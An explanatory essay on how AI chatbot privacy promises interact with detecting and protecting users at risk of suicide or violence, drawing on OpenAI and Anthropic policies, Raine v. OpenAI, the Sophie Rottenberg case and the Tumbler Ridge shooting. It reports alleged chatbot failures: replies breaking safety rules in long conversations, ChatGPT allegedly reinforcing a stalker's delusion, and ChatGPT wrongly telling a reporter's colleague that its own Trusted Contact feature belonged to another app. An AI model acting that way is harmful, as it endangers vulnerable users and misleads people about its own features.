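# User privacy promises and the duty to detect users in danger

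## What AI services promise about privacy and what detecting danger requires

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use large language models to answer people's messages. More than a billion people a week use OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and some of them write about suicide or about hurting someone else. The companies promise these users several forms of privacy. Courts, legislators and bereaved families increasingly want them to notice when a user is in danger and act. The law can require this to different degrees. A duty to monitor requires a company to look for danger. A duty to respond requires it to act in a set way once a user expresses danger, and a duty to warn requires it to tell a threatened person or the authorities about a danger it knows of.

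In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote that some of the company's principles "are in conflict". He wanted conversations with AI to have the same legal protection as conversations with a doctor or a lawyer, but with exceptions. Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and people might review threats to someone's life. How deep the conflict is depends on which privacy promise is meant. "Privacy" can refer to at least seven promises, and several of them don't prevent a company from detecting a user in danger.

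### The promises

The most familiar promise is that the company will not train its models on what users type. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, this has been the default since 1 March 2023 for businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API (the programming interface on which other companies build their own products). Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company may train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic also offers an opt-out, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such policies, reproduces a clause under which Anthropic uses conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even if the user has opted out.

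Limited retention is a promise to keep chats only for a set time. When a ChatGPT user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, and it deletes "temporary" chats automatically on the same schedule. Both rules have exceptions for safety and legal reasons. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for deleted Claude conversations, and up to five years, in de-identified form, for conversations from users who allow training. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years, rather than the 30 days for an ordinary deleted chat. It also keeps the chat's classifier scores for up to seven years. A classifier is a program that rates text for one property, such as signs of suicidal intent.

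Zero data retention goes further, because the company keeps no copy of prompts and answers after replying. OpenAI offers it to approved API customers but not to people using ordinary ChatGPT. The one standing exception is for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. Anthropic has moved toward keeping more data from its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since 9 June 2026 it has kept their prompts and outputs for 30 days, on every platform that offers them, to support its safety work. Its *API and data retention* applies the rule to every Fable and Mythos model up to version 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception.

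A promise to limit human review restricts staff and contractors but still allows automated scanning. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a plan in which automated systems detect safety problems and only the most serious, such as threats to someone's life, may reach a "small, highly vetted team" of people. Some business customers have stricter terms, under which OpenAI keeps encrypted logs and bars its staff from reading them unless the law requires it.

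Encryption is the privacy term most likely to mislead, because the company normally holds the keys and can still read the messages. Encryption in transit protects a message from interception on its way to the company, and encryption at rest protects the stored copy if someone steals the disk. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists both as standard, and OpenAI also lets business customers control their own keys.

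End-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading messages because only the communicating parties hold the keys. Messaging apps can offer this because the company only carries the messages. With a chatbot, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) pointed out, the provider is often one of the ends. Even perfect encryption of the channel between a user and ChatGPT would still deliver readable text to OpenAI. The nearest substitute is confidential computing, which processes data inside isolated hardware meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. Axios gave Apple's Private Cloud Compute as an example of a partial answer. OpenAI's November 2025 plan included "client-side encryption" that would in effect make chats inaccessible "even to OpenAI" while automated safety detection continued.

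### The stages of protecting a user

Protecting a user in danger also breaks into parts, and a company can do some without the others.

First, a classifier or the chatbot's own model detects signs of danger in the text. The chatbot then responds within the conversation, without anyone else learning of it. It may change its tone, decline to give dangerous details, or point to a crisis line. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes Claude's suicide and self-harm classifier, which triggers a crisis banner.

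Logging means storing the conversation, or a note or score about it. Human review means having the company's staff or contractors read a flagged conversation. Escalation means telling someone outside the company, whether a parent, a contact the user chose, an emergency service or the police. OpenAI does some of this, under different rules for teenagers and adults. Unlike the other stages, escalation requires the company to know who the user is and whom to call.

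A chatbot differs from a telephone line in the early stages of detection. A telephone company can connect a call without understanding it, so it would have to take the extra step of listening in to find out that a caller is suicidal. A chatbot has to process a person's words to answer them, and the same computation can detect that the person needs a different kind of reply. The text can then be deleted without anyone having read it. OpenAI's API already includes a small example, a moderation service that scores text for categories including self-harm. OpenAI lists the service as retaining no data, even for customers without zero data retention.

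This removes much of the supposed conflict. A duty to respond inside the conversation is compatible with nearly every privacy promise a chatbot company can make. Conflicts arise mainly when a duty requires the company to remember what users said, have a person read it, or contact someone outside the conversation. The table compares the promises with the stages. "Open" means that the promise allows the company to carry out that stage.

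| Promise | Automated detection | In-conversation response | Logging | Human review | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on inputs | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Limited retention | Open | Open | Open until the deadline | Open until the deadline | Open until the deadline |
| Zero data retention | Each interaction alone | Open | Blocked | Blocked | Only on an automatic signal |
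| Limited human review | Open | Open | Open | Only in the excepted cases | Open, but unchecked outside those cases |
| Encryption in transit and at rest, company holds the keys | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| End-to-end encryption between people | Blocked, except on a user's device | Blocked, except on a user's device | Blocked in readable form | Blocked, unless a participant reports | Blocked, unless a participant reports |
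| Confidential computing | Open, inside the hardware | Open, inside the hardware | Blocked in readable form | Blocked | Only on a signal that the software sends out |

A promise not to train models on users' data doesn't prevent a company from detecting that a user is in danger, so it can't explain a failure to do so. Encryption that stops the company from reading conversations rules out human review, but automated detection and response can still work.

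### What zero retention takes away

The drawback of zero data retention is harder to see because each conversation is still checked, but without the user's history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look harmless by itself but alarming next to what the same person wrote in an earlier chat. For consumer ChatGPT, the company addresses this with "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that a specially trained model writes and the company keeps for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the notes and the accompanying training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The company built those tests from difficult scenarios, so they don't show how often history is decisive in everyday use. The improvement is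 still consistent with clinical experience. Saltz and Leibowicz name past self-harm and past suicide attempts as the strongest predictors clinicians have, and note that most AI systems have no access to this information.

A zero-retention service cannot save such a note on the company's own servers. OpenAI has been testing a way around this. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which keeps the history either in storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions and send OpenAI the category and severity of a problem, but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's 30-day rule for the same kind of customer. Both companies therefore agree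 that checking one exchange at a time misses some problems, but they differ over who should hold the record.

Neither company built its scheme around suicidal users. The dangers OpenAI lists are people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as research, and AI agents that exceed their instructions. Distressed people may well use a business's app, though, and any full alert goes to the business, which can choose what to share with OpenAI. OpenAI's documentation likewise makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' conduct and for "any moderation and reporting requirements under applicable law". The privacy promise moves the job of watching over users to a company that may be much smaller and may have no safety staff.

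### What makes a promise binding

Companies write their own privacy policies, and in the United States much of a policy's legal force comes from the law against deception. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that enforces it, treats a broken privacy promise as deceptive. In a 2023 case, the agency alleged that BetterHelp, an online counseling service, had promised to keep clients' health information private and then passed data about them, including email addresses, to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, and the order in the case bars it from sharing health data for advertising.

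Deception depends on what the company led people to believe, so the wording matters a great deal. OpenAI's European policy reserves the right to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged" on its platforms to prevent misuse, and to use personal data "to prevent harm to you or others". A company that has told its users this is hardly deceiving them when a classifier scans their messages. It would be in a much worse position if it had promised that nobody could ever read a chat and then set up a review team. (A prominent promise with a contradictory exception deep in the terms might still mislead people. The fine print is not a complete defense.)

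Business customers also have contracts, and these contain exceptions. OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for a specific model if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but it must first notify the customer in writing. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

### What overrides a promise: the New York Times case

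A court can override these promises. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and in May 2025 the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. For millions of people, deleting a chat no longer erased it, contrary to what OpenAI had told them. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* summarizes the background to the order.

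OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. Zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. OpenAI objected that the order broke its commitments to users. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection because, Dataconomy reports, OpenAI's own terms of service already allowed it to preserve data for legal requirements.

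OpenAI's general obligation to save new logs ended by agreement as of 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had listed.

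A separate dispute was over whether OpenAI had to hand over users' conversations. The Times first asked for 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI, but the dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 the court upheld the orders to produce that sample in de-identified form. Judge Stein rejected the argument that this would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI complied with the orders.

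Psychiatric Times' opinion article *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (December 2025) cited the preservation order as evidence for its title, apparently on the mistaken assumption that the order was still in effect. The title overstates the problem, but the episode does expose a weakness in promises to delete data later. A court can demand any log that exists, including logs kept to protect users at risk. A newspaper with a copyright claim unrelated to mental health could obtain such logs, but not data the company had never stored.

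### How often an alert is right

A company that has kept every stage open is still looking for a small share of its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the figure may change materially as its methods improve.

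Take 1,000,000 weekly users. At 0.15%, 1,500 of them show explicit signs and 998,500 do not. Now assume a classifier with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who show the signs, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of those who don't. (These are illustrative numbers and not those of any company's system.) It flags

- 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 people who do show the signs, and
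- 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 people who do not.

That makes 11,335 alerts, of which only 1,350, or 12%, are right, even though most people would call the classifier very accurate. For half the alerts to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.86%. OpenAI likewise notes in a footnote that even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives.

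Showing explicit signs is also very different from being in immediate danger. If 10 users in the million are in immediate danger (again an assumption), the classifier catches 9 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 0.1% of its alerts are right. Clinicians can't solve this problem by judging better. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

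Scoring messages one at a time, as some filters do, makes the problem of false flags worse. Someone who sends 100 messages in a week, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has a 63% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because people reuse phrases, but the heaviest users would still get the most false flags.

Human review can make alerts much more accurate. If reviewers read all 11,335 alerts, recognize 90% of the true ones and dismiss 95% of the false ones, they pass on 1,215 true alerts and about 500 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct rises from 12% to about 71%. A company gives up this improvement when it adopts encryption that prevents its own staff from reading conversations. At a billion weekly users, however, the same rates would produce over 11 million alerts a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each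 would take more than 23,000 full-time readers, who would spend most of their time on the private conversations of people who were never at risk. Review also helps very little with immediate danger, where fewer than 2 alerts in 100 would be correct even after it.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the alert triggers. Showing a crisis line to nine people who don't need it may briefly irritate them, but sending police to their homes could do much more harm. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that emergency intervention can be fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and many people keep quiet about suicidal thoughts because they fear being committed to a hospital. If a company alerted emergency services based on the classifier alone, most of its alerts would be about people who weren't in danger, and some people who were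 in danger might stop talking about their suicidal thoughts.

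## How ChatGPT handles users who talk about suicide

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company's policy in August 2025 was not to refer suicidal users to the police if they were a danger only to themselves, "to respect people's privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". If a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team read the conversation and could ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police.

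OpenAI therefore relied on the conversation itself to protect suicidal users. Since early 2023, it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond supportively. Classifiers block replies that go against this training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. ChatGPT directs someone who expresses suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to an online directory of helplines elsewhere.

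Privacy explains only part of the difference between the two procedures. OpenAI already ran classifiers on these chats and was willing to have staff read them when a third person was at risk, so it wasn't promising that nobody would look. It protected the user's expectation that nobody outside the company would find out. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, since the target of a threat never agreed to the user's privacy, while a suicidal user is risking only their own life. But this is a reason not to involve the police, and it doesn't explain why the company's trained reviewers would read threats to others and not conversations about suicide.

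OpenAI also admitted two weaknesses. Its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked. Its safeguards also worked less reliably in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its own rules. The second weakness is more worrying because people who confide in a chatbot for months have the longest conversations.

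### Parental alerts

The policy changed first for teenagers. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI promised new guardrails for teenagers and people in distress by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Later that month it introduced parental controls, which let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. OpenAI alerts the parent if it finds signs of acute distress in the teenager's chats. The parent doesn't get the full transcript, as ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* notes. In his September post on teenagers, Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't and harm was imminent, the authorities.

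For minors, OpenAI gave up the idea that a suicidal user's conversation should stay between the user and the chatbot. Most people would accept that a parent has a stronger claim to know than a stranger does. But alerts go only to parents who have linked an account, and those parents are probably more worried than average to begin with. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. "We were not worried," his father said, as quoted in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Parents who think of ChatGPT as a homework tool have little reason to look for a suicide alert in its settings.

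It's hard to tell how many families use the controls. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) mentions "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no number.

### Trusted Contact

Adults got a voluntary version on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. Until they accept, the feature is off.
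2. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person first and suggests ways to begin.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text message or notification in the app.

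The message tells the contact that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks them to check in. It links to expert advice on handling such a conversation and contains no quotations or other details from the chat. Either person can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI does not call the police or an ambulance at any step in this process, though ChatGPT may urge the user to call for help.

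This design avoids much of the conflict between privacy and protection, because the user agrees to the disclosure in advance and chooses who will receive it. It also reduces the harm from false alarms, because human review removes some of them and the rest lead to an awkward phone call from a friend rather than a police visit. OpenAI concedes that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

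An hour is quick for a crisis that has built up over weeks but may be too slow for someone in immediate danger. The contact also has to judge the urgency with almost no information, because the same message could follow a passing dark remark or a definite plan. If OpenAI included more detail, fewer people would probably nominate a contact.

A bigger problem is that people have to know the feature exists. Rhitu Chatterjee, a reporter for the American public broadcaster NPR, uses ChatGPT but had never received a notice about it, and neither had her editor. For *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published in September, she asked a colleague who had never used the chatbot to open an account. The setup didn't mention Trusted Contact. When the colleague asked about it aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. It acknowledged the feature only after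 Chatterjee insisted that it was part of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice conversations and that the company was working on this. She said that in typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That is late, because the user has to choose someone who then has to accept, which can take days. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Raila described "good adoption" but gave no figures. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so even a popular optional feature could miss most of them.

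Other companies handle this differently. Anthropic's Claude shows a crisis banner, and Google's Gemini also points people to crisis lines. Meta has begun alerting parents to repeated warning signs, according to techyes' *Chatgpt trusted contact emergency self harm notification*. Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, built a separate model for teenagers, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. In November 2025, it closed open-ended chat to under-18s. This doesn't require anyone to read minors' conversations, but the company does need a way to tell who is a minor.

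### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI published its August 2025 policy the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines bring claims for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, and much of their case relies on what OpenAI's systems detected.

The complaint excerpted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. It also alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. No court has yet tested these allegations.

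If the numbers are right, they're hard to explain as ordinary classifier errors. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, as in the earlier example, Adam would have had to send about 37,700 harmless messages to get 377 false flags, or roughly 180 a day for the seven months he used ChatGPT. Errors do cluster in practice, though, and someone writing a novel about suicide could set off hundreds of false flags. One flagged message is weak evidence that a person is in danger, but hundreds on one account are a good reason for somebody to review it. A company can only count them if it keeps a record for each account.

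The classifier also seems to have failed on the day Adam died. According to Courthouse News, the Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last image he sent a self-harm score of 0%. A system that judged that image alone would have done nothing, despite months of warnings in his history.

The Raines also argue in their complaint that OpenAI could have identified and stopped dangerous conversations and directed Adam to safety resources, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They want changes including mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. Age verification would reduce privacy for adults too, since they would also have to prove their age. Ending a conversation automatically would not reveal it to outsiders, but it would leave a suicidal person alone at a bad moment unless the chatbot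 offered other help first.

The family later amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*. They now argue that OpenAI deliberately weakened its self-harm safeguards before Adam died.

In court on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. It also pointed to Adam's statements that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT.

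The figure of 100 supports both sides. It's evidence that the safeguard worked as OpenAI designed it, and that the complaint leaves out a good deal of what ChatGPT told him. It also means that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times and OpenAI never did more than repeat the suggestion. A friend who had recommended a helpline that often would probably have tried something else.

The lawsuit has also exposed Adam's conversations. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the company gave the court his chat transcripts under seal because they were sensitive. A December update adds that the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. Both sides need the transcripts to make their case, and Adam can't be consulted about their use.

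The case is now part of a larger proceeding. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts 12. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, to which strict product liability would not apply. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

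The flags matter more if a family can sue only for negligence, because it then has to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the 377 flags would be some of the best evidence it could have. Under strict liability, the family can win by proving that a defective design caused the harm, even if the company was careful.

### Flags as evidence

Other plaintiffs are using OpenAI's records in the same way. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of people shot in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing because OpenAI flagged the shooter's account and did not report it to the police. In another California case, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. A human team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion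 Through ChatGPT*. Human review should make detection more accurate, but here it also lets the plaintiff argue that people at OpenAI saw the danger and let him back in.

This creates a bad incentive. Imagine two chatbot companies whose users are equally at risk. One scores every message, keeps the scores and acts on only the worst few, while the other doesn't monitor messages. After a death, the first company's files contain a dated list of warnings that it didn't act on. The second company has no such list, so the family has to argue that it should have been monitoring. A cautious lawyer might advise the first company to keep fewer scores or delete them sooner, and could describe either change to the public as an improvement in privacy.

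The lawyer might equally advise the company to pass on every automatic alert. That would protect the company from the charge that it knew and did nothing, but it would burden users, since most of the alerts are likely to be wrong.

However, companies also have reasons to keep looking for users in danger. OpenAI needed Adam's conversations to say that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A company without such records can't show what its chatbot did right. Not looking may itself be a design defect or a failure to take reasonable care, especially when competitors show that detection is possible. Detection also prevents some deaths, and therefore some lawsuits.

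A partial record can be worse for a company than a full one. Anthropic, for example, keeps classifier scores for up to seven years but the flagged text for only two. In the fifth year, a court could find a high self-harm score with no conversation left to explain it. OpenAI's safety summaries, the notes that ChatGPT keeps about earlier warning signs, could also mislead a court. OpenAI reports that they averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. That's accurate enough to help a chatbot answer more carefully, but a lawyer might later present a mistaken note as proof of what the company knew.

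Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists failures to discourage suicide and violence among the harms in the complaints. The attorneys general also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. These demands are only just compatible, because OpenAI would have to learn more about who its young users are and watch them more closely for danger, while collecting less data about them for other purposes.

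### Sophie Rottenberg and mandatory escalation

The best-known argument for requiring companies to alert someone when a user is in danger comes from the family of Sophie Rottenberg, which chose not to sue. Rottenberg was a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst who had spent the summer of 2024 traveling and had climbed Mount Kilimanjaro. That autumn she told her parents about anxiety and poor sleep, which they attributed to her job search. Around Thanksgiving she first used the word "depression." She died by suicide in early February 2025.

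NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes what a ChatGPT user's family learned after her death. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry. She had told it about suicidal thoughts she had kept from her parents, best friend and human therapist. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 line, but nobody knows whether she called.

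Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people. This is the case for mandatory escalation, because if a user discloses the danger only to a chatbot, and it doesn't alert anyone, nobody who could help will find out. Wilcox told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and that these tools don't connect them with one. Trusted Contact might not have helped Sophie, since she would have had to nominate one of the people she was hiding her thoughts from. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, points out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they're a burden on others, and she doubts that a chatbot can help them overcome that belief.

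Some plaintiffs now treat not calling emergency services as a failing in itself. Habib's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended his son's conversation nor alerted emergency services. To alert them, OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, would have had to identify and locate a 15-year-old in Lebanon and then reach the right service there.

But Sophie may have told ChatGPT because it would tell no one. She had a therapist, loving parents and a close friend, and she withheld the truth from all of them. If she had known that ChatGPT would report her, she might have withheld the truth from it too. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that part of the technology's appeal is that it is free, always available and "not judging". Michael Allison's article about Trusted Contact for the technology site Notebookcheck, *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*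 (2026), suggests that closer oversight may backfire with the people most at risk.

How strong this reply is depends on how much good the conversation does by itself. Let *b* be the chance that talking to the chatbot, with nobody else told, prevents a suicide. Let *a* be the extra chance that an alert prevents it, and *s* the share of people in danger who would stop confiding if they knew that the company might alert someone. Without escalation the chance of prevention is *b*. With escalation it is (1 − *s*)(*a* + *b*), if people who stop confiding get no benefit from either. Escalation does better when

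*a* > *b* × *s* / (1 − *s*).

Suppose that conversation alone would prevent 4 suicides among 100 people in danger. If alerts made 20% of them go silent, the alerts would have to prevent more than 1 further suicide per 100 people who keep talking. If half went silent, the alerts would have to prevent more than 4. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores the harm that false alarms do to everyone else, but it shows that the disagreement is partly about how much conversation itself helps. Someone who thinks that chatbots comfort people and steer them toward help should worry a lot about driving them away. Reiley's view of her daughter's case implies that conversation didn't help Sophie, or even harmed her, because the chatbot took the place of people who could have acted. If that were true in general, people would lose nothing by going silent with the chatbot, and almost any alert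 that worked would be worth having.

The publicized cases of people talking to ChatGPT about suicide are probably not typical, because newspapers and courts hear about the conversations that ended in a death and hardly ever about someone who felt better afterward. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside runs peer support groups for people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts, and many members now occasionally use chatbots alongside human support. In focus groups earlier in 2026, they said they would like to choose, while thinking clearly, someone to reach when the thoughts became overwhelming. That supports offering Trusted Contact to every user at sign-up. It is weaker support for mandatory escalation, because people who join a support group have already told somebody about their suicidal thoughts.

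OpenAI is in a good position to estimate *s*. Before anyone notifies an enrolled user's contact, ChatGPT already tells the user that this may happen. OpenAI could measure how many users stop writing about suicide after they see that message. Some will have stopped because they felt better or called the contact themselves, so OpenAI would have to ask some of these users why they stopped.

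## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts. The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

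Eight months earlier, staff at OpenAI had reviewed her use of ChatGPT and banned her account. They did not tell the police.

The suicide lawsuits are largely about warning signs that OpenAI's software detected and that, the families say, nobody acted on. In the Tumbler Ridge case, people reviewed the account and closed it. The dispute is over what else a company must do in that situation, and whether OpenAI knew enough by June 2025 to have a duty to warn anyone.

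### What OpenAI knew

About two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the case in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. According to the letter, an automated system flagged the user's account for human review. The reviewers banned her for breaking OpenAI's usage policies but did not refer her to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning."

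In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, British Columbia's government alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended calling the police and that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. This claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Other lawsuits blame the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI denies those claims.

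These versions differ on who made the decision, and no court has tested either. If the safety team did recommend a referral, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that no reasonable reviewer would have seen a danger. But the recommendation wouldn't settle whether OpenAI should have called the police, because reviewers often disagree about borderline cases, and a company that called whenever one of them was worried would call very often.

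The ban achieved little. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return failed to connect it to her. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. Even a ban that keeps a dangerous person off the service does not protect the people around her. If she returns unnoticed, the company also can't connect her new activity to the history that made her look dangerous.

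### How the referral rule changed

OpenAI's old test for referring an account to law enforcement was whether it could see "planning" that was credible and imminent. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, the means and the timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new protocol, she wrote, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement".

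She also promised Solomon that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated systems. In the spring, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, sets out the new procedure. Software flags an account, and trained reviewers read the flagged activity in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that OpenAI's post doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge.

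The important change is from planning to risk, but the new rule still uses the word "imminent", which fits this case badly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. A strict reading of the new rule could lead to the same conclusion, although OpenAI says it would not. Requiring imminence is sensible when the response is breaking down a door. It makes less sense for a warning, which is most useful while the police, a doctor or a family still have time to act.

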